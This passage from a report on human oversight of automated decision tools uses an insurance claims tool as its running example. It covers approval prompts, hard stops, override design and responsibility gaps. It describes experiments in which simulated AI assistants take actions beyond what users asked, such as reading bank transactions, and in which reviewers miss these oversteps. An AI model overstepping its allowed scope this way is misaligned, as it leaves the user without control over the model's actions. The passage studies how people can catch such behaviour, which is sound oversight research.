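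The agents' code may have got better, in which case approving more of it was sensible. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general, but the agents may still have improved. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, because it needs fewer of them.

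Some of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Software that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust may therefore be measuring tiredness.

### Asking less often

One experiment gives a reason to be cautious about asking users for confirmation less often. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

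People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven out-of-bounds actions, far more than Anthropic's testers did, but the two percentages measure quite different things. The people in this group saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and people search harder when what they are looking for is common. Some of the oversteps were also mild, and 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

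Another group first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the oversteps. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, though Yan didn't test this. Yan also added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended.

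Similarly, a rule that the insurer's tool should "ask about unusual claims" would leave open which claims count as unusual, whereas a rule that it may never refuse a claim with an unread document sets a specific limit in advance.

### Soft stops and hard stops

A soft stop is a warning the user can dismiss, and a hard stop is a block the user can't pass alone. The claims tool might show a soft stop to a reviewer who is about to approve a refusal without opening the plumber's report. It might use a hard stop to hold the refusal of any claim above $50,000 until a manager signs it.

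Warnings can help even though doctors dismiss many of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of computer alerts and prompts, most of which interrupted the prescriber. Almost all the studies reported better prescribing.

The best-known trial of a hard stop began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues had published the year before. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists were already phoning doctors who ordered both drugs.

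The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners to either this usual practice or a new alert that blocked the order. A doctor could get past the alert by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, so Strom and Schinnar call it a "nearly hard-stop" alert.

Doctors did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the comparison group that would have set off the alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, so even a block seems to become less effective with repetition.

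Four of the 52 patients the alerts concerned did not get needed treatment on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and doctors failed to prescribe it to another, who was critically ill. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, reported that none of the four came to harm, but the university's ethics board still ended the trial early. At the start, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to deny it to the comparison group.

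Strom and Schinnar could not say whether the alert did more good than harm, because they had not checked how many patients bled after taking both drugs. The trial compared the hard stop with a phone call, so it doesn't show how well a soft stop would have worked. But it shows that a block can cause errors of its own. Nobody would have noticed the four delays without looking for them each month.

A hard stop in the claims tool could do similar damage. If the manager who must sign large refusals is on holiday, a family living in a hotel has to wait for a decision and can't appeal until they get one. The insurer needs a deputy who can sign, a deadline, and a count of the people the block has delayed.

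### Approving a plan or each action

An AI agent that gathers evidence for a claim might e-mail the plumber, order an inspection and search weather records. The reviewer could approve each action separately or approve the whole plan at the start.

In Anthropic's report, users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single prompts, which suggests that people engage more with plans. A plan also gives them more evidence of whether the agent has understood the task. But a user may reject a plan because they have changed their mind or want a different style, and the report doesn't include the number of faulty plans people caught.

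In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. They planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans. Some participants only had to click "Proceed". Others first had to identify an assumption behind a step, imagine what would happen if a step failed, or do both.

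None of these questions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the plain button. People who identified assumptions accepted faulty work least often and people who imagined failures accepted it most often, and only the difference between those two groups was significant. An adjusted analysis linked the assumptions question to less accurate feedback than the plain button. Participants considered the question about failures more helpful, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a design.

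Another weakness of approving a plan is that the agent may not follow it. The claims tool should ask again before doing anything the plan left out, such as ordering a second inspection. It could also pause partway for confirmation, since catching a mistake at step three saves redoing steps four to ten. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), an experiment with 48 people, confirming at intermediate points cut the time to finish a task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results don't show that people caught more errors.

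### A second person, or a way to undo

Some organisations require two people to approve important decisions. Two reviewers who each independently catch 60% of the tool's errors will together catch 84%, and two who each catch 13.6% will together catch about 25%. These figures are upper limits, because two people who read the same smudged report tend to make the same mistake. A second reviewer who can see that the first has approved may not read the file at all.

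A second $20 review has to recover its cost by catching errors the first one missed. If each review catches 60% of the errors that reach it, and we ignore correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change, a second review of a small payment saves money only when the tool had at least a 21% chance of being wrong. If a wrong refusal costs a family $5,000, the threshold falls to about 1.7%. A second review may therefore make sense for many refusals, but hardly ever for small payments.

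Designers can replace confirmation with undo for actions that are easy to reverse. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files in the user's project without asking, since programmers can restore earlier versions. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is reversible, which would help people focus on the actions they can't undo.

The hour in which a reviewer can cancel a routine request for documents works the same way. Undo doesn't suit refusals, because by the time the insurer withdraws the letter, the family may have given up on the claim or borrowed money for repairs. Undo also depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and a customer is more likely to report a missing payment than an overpayment.

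### Own judgement first

A reviewer who sees the tool's verdict first may read the file only to confirm it. To prevent this, the designer can hide the verdict until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, meaning any device that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click before they saw the suggestion.

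When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they had a forcing device. The devices didn't significantly reduce over-reliance on the full decision, including the replacement, or improve accuracy across all the questions. People without AI still did best on the questions the AI got wrong. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three devices and found no significant differences between them, so the 48% doesn't show the effect of judging first alone. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy hard thinking.

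*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested, in isolation, the effect of judging a case before seeing the AI's answer. Thirty doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's.

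The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten cases, the picture of the sound came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, people who judged first gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Only three people in each group mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable.

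The gap in the last block could be due to chance. Scores varied so much within each group of 24 that a gap this large would appear about one time in eleven even if the order made no difference. The groups' scores changed differently across the four blocks (p = 0.037), but their overall averages were nearly the same, so the people who judged first were probably slightly ahead earlier on. The safest conclusion is that judging first brought no overall benefit, rather than that it did harm.

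If the gap is real, fatigue from answering twice per case is an unlikely cause, because it should have made people's first answers worse, and these showed no significant decline. The same evidence counts against the idea that the mismatched pictures confused them, or that this group was worse at judging heart sounds. They lost accuracy by giving up correct judgements after the AI had answered.

That may have been reasonable, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If there are only two possible answers and their errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that the doctor is the one who is wrong when they disagree. Someone who judges first sees each disagreement clearly. Schlicker and colleagues found that the group's confidence in its first answers fell although its accuracy held up, which fits this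 explanation, but they did not set out to test it. People may also have given more weight to whatever came last, which was the AI's answer for one group and the recording for the other.

Differences between the two experiments may explain why forcing people to think seemed to help in the first. A person could see the rice on the plate and notice that the AI had left it off its list of ingredients. The heart-sound AI displayed pictures of each recording, but its recommendation was just "normal" or "abnormal", so a mistake was probably harder to spot. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another case where forcing people to think failed: three forcing devices did not reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

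Having doctors judge first still gives the insurer a useful record of every disagreement. A doctor who is right 75% of the time should disagree with a 96% accurate AI in about 27% of cases, and with an AI that is always wrong in 75% of cases. Few participants noticed such a change, but a simple program could count the disagreements and raise an alarm if the rate rose.

### Keeping reviewers engaged

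Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think that redesigning the prompt won't be enough, because long use of AI wears down the attention and skill that reviewers need. They want developers and employers to combine several measures:

- Friction: reviewers record their own view first, choose when to see the AI's output, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
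- Choice of decisions: the agent has fixed limits, presents related actions together, and leaves routine checks to software.
- Monitoring: the employer watches for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay the same, and plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.
- Training: reviewers regularly do the work without AI, and learn which errors to expect and how to notice their own attention flagging.
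- Scheduling: the employer enforces breaks, rotates tasks and splits long supervision into shifts.
- Roles: reviewers know the subject, don't profit from approving, and have no targets that reward speed.

These proposals draw on earlier research, and Mitchell and colleagues have not tested them together. Experiments support giving people some of the work back, but results are mixed on having them make their own judgment before they see the AI's. The advice on roles rests mostly on common sense, but it is hard to dispute, because a reviewer who must clear 90 files a day will skip pages however well the screen presents them.

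Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to rate staff. People also adapt to what an employer measures. If the insurer requires two minutes per file, some reviewers will leave the file open for two minutes without reading it.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise. They also worry that if a developer treats approvals as a sign of success when training the software, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next version will produce more of them. They give no example of this happening, but the insurer can reduce the risk by letting the software company train only on decisions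 that an audit has confirmed.

### Rules for the claims tool

The evidence supports some design rules better than others.

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Keep prompts few, and settle routine cases by firm rules instead of "ask" | The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to 5% as prompts mounted up. Yan's participants mostly wrote "ask" rules and blocked less. |
| Show the exact action, its effect and the evidence | Unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 24% in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, mostly because people had more information. |
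| Ask about the handling of a whole claim, and again if the tool departs from the plan | Users reject far more plans than single prompts, but Ghosh and colleagues found that people still accept faulty ones. |
| Let software check first, and have a person review every refusal as well | The automated check caught far more than testers did, but it misjudges consent, and nobody has measured careful reviewers with something at stake. |
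| Use a hard stop only where waiting does less harm than a mistake, with a deputy and a deadline | The alert that Strom and Schinnar describe changed prescribing but delayed treatment for four of 52 patients. |
| Use undo only for actions that the insurer can fully reverse | Anthropic's product works this way, but no experiment here compares undo with confirmation. |
| Hide the verdict on a sample of claims, and have software count the disagreements | Buçinca and colleagues found some benefit from forcing people to think, and Schlicker and colleagues found none from judging first. The count doesn't depend on reviewers noticing a change. |
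| Hide the first reviewer's decision from the second | This follows from the arithmetic of independent checks, without a direct test. |
| Never treat silence as approval of a refusal | This follows from the insurer's own rule that a person must be involved in every refusal. |

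## Designing override options

At a confirmation step, the reviewer can reject a recommendation before it takes effect. But some mistakes surface later or affect many claims at once. For example, a customer may phone about a wrong refusal, or a reviewer may notice that the tool has treated a whole street's flood claims as slow leaks. For each kind of override, the insurer has to decide who may use it, how quickly it works, what the tool does in the meantime and how normal operation resumes. The table shows one possible set of rules.

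| Override | Who may use it | Within what time | What the tool does next | How normal running resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a recommendation | The reviewer handling the claim | Before the letter or money leaves | Leaves that claim to a person for good | At once, with the next claim |
| Edit a fact, a clause or an amount | The reviewer handling the claim | Before the letter or money leaves | Recalculates that claim with the correction | At once, and the correction doesn't carry over to other claims |
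| Reverse a decision | A reviewer who did not make it | Refusals at any time, payments within 30 days | Reopens the claim and sends nothing more | When a person records the new decision |
| Halt the tool | Any reviewer | Takes effect within a minute | Sends no letters or money, but goes on reading files | When a manager has found the cause and approves a restart |
| Suspend one class of claims | Any team leader | Takes effect within a minute, and a manager looks at it again every week | Gathers documents for that class but recommends nothing | When the tool passes a test on recent claims of that class |

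Any reviewer can halt the tool, but only a manager can restart it, because a needless halt usually does less harm than a premature restart. The tool normally pays 550 small claims a day by itself, so a two-day halt would leave about 1,100 payments waiting. If the tool released them all at once, any fault the manager had missed would affect the whole batch before anyone noticed. It is safer to release 50, check them at a cost of $1,000, and then release the rest.

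The 30-day limit on reversing payments protects customers, who may already have spent the money on repairs. Refusals can be reversed at any time because a wrong refusal costs the family far more than a second review costs the insurer.

### Stepping in without shutting down

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people need options between shutting a system down and letting it run. A system has intervenability if its interface gives people several ways to change its behavior temporarily and lets them return it to normal afterwards. Herrmann sorts these interventions into six levels, which are unrelated to levels of automation and describe how much mental effort an intervention takes, mainly in planning.

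| Level | What the person does | Example from the claims tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects a decision until new information arrives or a deadline passes | Holds a claim until the plumber's report comes in |
| 2 | Rejects or changes the decision in the current case | Pays a claim that the tool wanted to refuse |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the current case | Corrects "slow leak" to "burst pipe" and lets the tool recalculate |
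| 4 | Changes rules to explore the effect on the current case | Removes the slow-leak exclusion to see if the tool would still refuse |
| 5 | Changes rules for a type of future case | Sends all flood claims to people for a week |
| 6 | Changes decisions in several linked cases, allowing for side effects | Holds every claim from one block of flats until a surveyor finds the leak |

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and adjust their actions but did not test them, and knows of no complete interface of this kind. The levels are useful as a checklist of options that a designer might have forgotten.

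The smaller options matter because people hesitate to use drastic ones. Herrmann notes that when stopping a system means a slow and costly restart, people tend to let it run or find an unofficial way round it. A reviewer who could only halt all 1,000 claims might accept ten doubtful flood decisions, but would probably suspend just the flood claims if the system allowed it.

Herrmann also lists requirements for the interface. Applied to the claims tool, the main ones are:

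- Before overriding, the reviewer can see what the override will affect, for instance "this will hold 43 claims".
- Everyone concerned can see whether the tool or a person is in control, including the call-centre staff who talk to customers.
- The control is quick to reach, and the reviewer can cancel it and undo its effects.
- The reviewer can correct the stage that went wrong. If the tool misread page nine, the reviewer changes that fact and leaves the rest of its work alone.

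Herrmann argues that an intervention must also end after a set time or event. Some lorry drivers switch off their automatic emergency braking because cars joining the motorway set it off needlessly, then forget to switch it on again. A button that paused the system for a short time and signalled when it was active again would prevent this.

The same rule would be risky for the claims tool. If a team leader stops the tool from handling flood claims because it misreads them, and the suspension runs out after a week, the tool will start misreading them again. A time limit should return the system to whichever state does less harm, which is on for a lorry's emergency braking and off for a faulty claims tool. The weekly check in the table keeps the suspension from being forgotten without automatically ending it.

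### When the person and the software disagree

Someone must also decide in advance whether the software or the person prevails when each keeps counteracting the other. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the flight-control software pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing dangerously high. The sensor was wrong on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The pilots could interrupt each push with a switch on the control column, but the software could push again five seconds after they released the switch. The Lion Air captain countered the software more than twenty times.

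The pilots also had a stronger override, a pair of switches that cut power to the motor the software was using. A different crew had used them on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used them too, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and the software pushed the nose down again. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) attributes the pilots' difficulty in overriding the software to limited transparency and inadequate training.

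Boeing's later changes to MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, largely concerned whether the pilots or the software prevails when they conflict. The software now compares readings from two sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once per event, and never harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the column.

Blocking a person's input can also be the right choice. In January 2009 Chesley Sullenberger landed an Airbus A320 on the Hudson River after birds had disabled both engines. In the last seconds he pulled the stick fully back at low speed, which could have stalled the aircraft, but the software kept the nose from rising beyond a safe angle. US accident investigators credited this protection with helping to improve the outcome, and all 155 people on board survived. Sullenberger later argued that the software had also kept him from using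 some lift that could have softened the landing.

The Airbus and Boeing systems were both meant to prevent a stall. The Airbus software limited what the pilot could do and drew on several sensors, whereas Boeing's relied on one sensor and moved the aircraft by itself. The Airbus approach can still fail. In October 2008, faulty sensor data made a Qantas A330 pitch down twice, injuring more than 100 people.

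*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) includes "defer to people" among 14 design rules drawn from the research literature and revised with practitioners. This is a sensible default for the insurer. The tool should overrule people only on a short written list of actions, such as paying the same invoice twice or approving one's own claim. The tool can check these against reliable records, and blocking them does little harm. Because these blocks are hard stops, a second person must be able to lift them.

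Herrmann would also allow software to end a person's intervention if the intervention might lead to danger. In an insurance office, where little happens within seconds, the tool can instead warn the team leader and wait for an answer.

### Why people leave an override unused

EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight: a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, the freedom to overrule it, and a real intention to protect the people affected. An override button meets only the first. Staff at Poland's public employment service had such a button but hardly used it.

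From 2014 to 2019, software sorted unemployed people in Poland into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. It scored 24 items, eight from existing records and sixteen that a job-centre counsellor filled in during an interview. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that about a third of people were placed in the third profile, for which most job centres had almost nothing to offer. Counsellors could change the profile, and by 2015, 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once, but they had changed only 0.58% of all cases. In later figures, the share of cases changed stayed below 4%.

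If the insurer's reviewers changed 0.58% of the 450 claims they check each day, they would change fewer than three. A tool that was wrong 6% of the time would make 27 errors in those claims. Nobody knows how many of the Polish profiles were wrong, so the low rate alone doesn't prove that counsellors let errors through. Their working conditions make it likely, though:

- Compulsory reasons: counsellors had to type a justification for each change. Accepting the computed profile required none.
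- Surveillance: a message on the screen reminded them that the system registered every change, and the ministry could check the changes.
- Time: there was one counsellor for every 234 unemployed people on average. In 2015, 69% of interviews lasted four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each of the sixteen items that the counsellor filled in.
- Superiors: EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.
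- Blame: AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

The ministry also told staff in its training material that they could change a profile if a person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers. This is odd guidance, because it presents the override more as a way to catch cheats than as a way to correct the software.

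In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and that some worked around it instead. In an example from their earlier article, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so counsellors ticked something else, such as "too much competition". One described making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. These workarounds weren't counted in the 0.58%, and they left false information in the records. The person affected couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right of appeal.

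Productivity targets can have the same effect without an explicit ban. EDPS reports that many employees in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, passed notices on without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

The insurer can work out how much of its reviewers' time an override takes. Suppose each reviewer must clear 90 claims in a 7.5-hour day, or one every five minutes. If an override adds ten minutes of typing and waiting for a supervisor, the reviewer loses the time for two other claims. At an error rate of 6%, a reviewer who caught every error would make five or six overrides a day and finish about 11 claims short of the target.

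Some obstacles to overriding are worth keeping, because having to give a reason or get a second opinion can stop a careless override. But the insurer should make disagreeing with the software about as easy as agreeing with it. It can offer a short list of reasons instead of an empty box, also ask for reasons on a sample of approvals, and leave the time spent on overrides out of the target. Requiring a supervisor's approval makes most sense for overrides that are hard to undo, such as a large payment. The insurer must also decide who is to blame for a wrong override, because reviewers will avoid overriding if only they can be blamed.

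### Whether overrides improve decisions

Some of the best evidence comes from a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a computed risk score to help decide whether to investigate calls about possible neglect or abuse. After the tool had been in use for some time, the county discovered that some of its inputs had been miscalculated, so staff had sometimes seen wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones.

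Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The errors were often mild, so the study is weaker evidence of how people would cope with a badly broken tool. It shows that people can detect errors nobody has warned them about, and that requiring a supervisor's approval need not stop them from overriding the recommendation.

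*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) also notes from the same work that, after the tool was introduced, more of the calls that staff passed on for investigation led to services for the family. The report takes this as proof that people and software together did better than either alone. Comparing the periods before and after the tool's introduction can't establish that, and receiving services doesn't prove that a child was in danger.

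Overrides in Allegheny County also made decisions less racially biased. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues calculated that the score alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, which staff cut to 9% by overriding it.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied US bail decisions, in which judges see an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, which an average over all judges would not have shown. These results rest on statistical comparisons between judges, because researchers can't observe how a detained defendant would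 have behaved if released.

How often doctors are right to override a drug-safety warning can depend heavily on the type of warning. In a 2014 study of 157,483 warnings to doctors treating outpatients, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that the doctors had overridden 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged 53% to be appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy warnings and 12% for warnings about patients with poor kidney function.

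In a 2018 study of intensive care, Adrian Wong and colleagues judged about 82% of doctors' dismissals of drug warnings appropriate. They found actual or potential harm from the drug after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate dismissals, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. To judge a warning system, hospitals therefore have to look at which warnings doctors dismiss rather than how often they dismiss them.

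### What separates good overrides from bad

Good overrides seem to depend on relevant information that the software lacks. Angelova and colleagues found signs that judges who overrode the software successfully used such information more, while the others overreacted to striking events. A shocking recent crime, for instance, might lead a judge to detain someone whose record otherwise suggests little risk.

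The same explanation would fit the drug warnings. A doctor may know that a patient listed as allergic to a drug has since taken it without trouble. But a kidney warning is based on a laboratory result, and the doctor seldom has better evidence about the patient's kidneys. Hotline staff had heard the caller and could look up the family's records.

The claims tool could therefore display the question, "What information do you have that the tool doesn't?" A reviewer who has phoned the plumber has a good answer, but a reviewer who feels uneasy because last week's claim from the same street was fraudulent doesn't, although the unease might justify a closer look.

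Even skilled reviewers need to be selective about overriding software that is usually right. Suppose they check 1,000 claims, of which the tool gets 60 wrong, and catch 60% of the errors. If they also wrongly override 1% of its 940 correct recommendations, they make 36 good overrides and about nine bad ones. At 5%, they make 47 bad ones, and the decisions end up worse than the tool's own. The break-even rate is about 3.8%, and it falls to about 1.2% if the tool gets only 20 claims wrong and reviewers still catch 60% of the errors. These figures treat all mistakes as equally serious, but the insurer should accept more doubtful overrides when they could save a family from a wrong refusal.

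### Letting people adjust the result

People are more willing to use software if they can change its output. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants forecast high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and could earn money for accuracy. After learning that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 points on average, they chose whether to use those forecasts or their own. Only 32% chose the model's forecasts when they had to accept them unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to ten points.

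A second experiment varied the size of the permitted adjustment. About 70% of participants chose the model whether they could move its forecasts by two, five or ten points, compared with just under half of those who could not change them. The size of the adjustment hardly affected people's choice, as long as they could make one. Participants who could adjust the model also made better forecasts, because more of them used it.

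This is a useful remedy for under-reliance, but an adjustment of two points gives people very little control and can't correct a forecast that is off by 40. If an insurer let reviewers change any payment by up to 2%, they might like the tool better, but they still couldn't help a family whose whole claim the tool had wrongly refused.

Being able to adjust a recommendation gives a person real control only if they can change the outcome when the software is badly wrong. Allowing only small adjustments can make sense where the software forecasts well and the worst error would cost little, as in ordering office supplies. When the software recommends a refusal, reviewers need the power to reject the whole recommendation.

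### What to record

The insurer can learn from overrides only if it records enough to reconstruct them. For each one, the tool should store:

- its recommendation, the version of the software and what the reviewer could see
- what the reviewer changed, and whether the mistake was in a fact, the choice of clause or the final decision
- the reason, and any evidence that was not in the file
- who made the override, when, and how long it took
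- what happened afterwards, such as an appeal or a repayment

The software already has most of this information. The reviewer only needs to pick a reason and attach any new evidence, perhaps with a comment.

A single override calls for no change to the software, but a pattern of overrides might. Herrmann gives the example of an office coffee machine with a knob for extra water. If one person turns it, the next cup should go back to normal, but if nearly everyone does, somebody should change the default setting. Similarly, if half of the week's overrides concern handwritten reports, the software company should look at how the tool reads handwriting. The pattern could also come from the reviewers, who might overturn refusals more readily for customers who write fluent letters. A tool that learned from those overrides would do the same.

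Retraining the tool on the reviewers' final decisions would also train it on their mistakes. In the example of 1,000 claims with a 1% rate of spoiled recommendations, there would be about 33 of these: 24 errors that the reviewers missed and nine that they introduced. The 24 missed errors are particularly harmful because they would enter the training data as confirmed by a person.

To avoid this, the insurer can take a random sample of both overrides and approvals and have an experienced person decide each claim again, without seeing what the tool or the reviewer decided. Only these checked claims should go into the training data. The sample needs to include approvals because a tool trained only on its own mistakes might overcorrect and start paying every claim for a slow leak. Before the new version goes live, the software company should test it on old claims, including those the previous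 version got right, and an expert should approve the change, as Herrmann suggests.

The same checks show which reviewers override well. With 50 checked overrides per reviewer, the insurer can distinguish a reviewer who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time, but not from one who is right 70% of the time. It should use the results for coaching first. If reviewers come to see the record as a list of offences, they will do what the Polish counsellors did and stop overriding, or hide their corrections in the data.

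Reviewers should also be told what happened to their corrections. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Even after the researchers improved the interface, the tutors remained unsure whether their feedback made any difference. They had some reason for doubt, since the researchers used the feedback to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for a missing link between feedback and changes to the assistant. For the claims tool, a short message would be enough. It could tell a reviewer that a second person confirmed last month's correction and that the tool now reads that plumber's forms correctly.

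## Assigning responsibility for decisions

An override record can show who approved a wrong refusal, but not whether that person deserves the blame. Fair blame usually requires control, meaning the person could have changed the outcome, and knowledge, meaning they knew enough to see what they should do. Ignorance isn't always an excuse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without knowing the rule, and who is still responsible because drivers have a duty to know it. A claims reviewer who had time to open page nine and didn't is in a similar position.

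Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, explain what the two conditions, control and knowledge, require. Control has to be real. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option", as is a right to object that the organisation routinely ignores. Knowledge can be imperfect, as long as the person understands the risk and what would reduce it. They add self-control, the ability to choose an action and follow it through, which can fail if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. In their view, someone who meets these conditions and also wants to reduce the risk is an effective overseer. If they are right, changes that make it fair to blame a reviewer also make the reviewer better at oversight.

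Decision-support software can weaken both conditions. It reduces control when it acts before anyone looks, as with the small payments, or when an override takes so long that a reviewer has time for only a few. It reduces knowledge when it selects what the reviewer sees. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a soldier who orders a drone to fire on the target it has identified, which is the wrong person because of a manufacturing defect. The soldier bears some responsibility, though most people would probably say less than if the soldier had used a pistol. A reviewer who decides from the tool's half-page summary also depends on information from somebody else's product.

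An organisation can easily overlook this loss because it can still write the duty into a job description. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish role responsibility (the duties an organisation gives someone) from causal responsibility (that person's actual contribution to the outcome). The two differ when someone has a duty but lacks the authority or the means to carry it out.

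### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap occurs when nobody had enough control and knowledge to be fairly held responsible. Andreas Matthias (2004) applied the idea to machines that learn while in use in *The responsibility gap*. He argued that neither the maker nor the operator can fairly be held responsible for what such a machine does, because neither can predict it. Society could either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

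Suppose the software company retrains the claims tool every month, and the tool starts refusing claims that mention a cellar. No programmer wrote such a rule and no manager approved it. Each reviewer sees only a few of these refusals, and every one comes with a plausible reason.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that learning is only one cause. Large organisations can produce gaps with quite simple software, because many people each contribute a little. They also argue that there are four kinds of gap:

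| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm, because all those involved have a good excuse | The refusals of claims that mention a cellar |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the decision to the people it concerns | A reviewer can't tell a customer why the tool marked a claim as suspicious |
| Public accountability | A public body's explanation of its decisions to citizens | A job centre can't explain a computed profile because a private contractor keeps the method secret |
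| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm, and who are able and motivated to do it | The software company's engineers consider wrongly refused families to be the insurer's problem |

The distinction is useful because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. If the insurer automatically compensated every family it wrongly refused, everyone would know who pays, but the families still wouldn't get an explanation, and no engineer would have a new reason to prevent the next mistake. Making the software explainable also has limits. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a few experts may be able to work out what a complex system did, but only long afterwards, too late to help the person who had to act.

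### Moral crumple zones

When nobody clearly deserves the blame, people often blame whoever was closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Here, the operator protects the technological system by taking the blame, despite having had only limited control over it.

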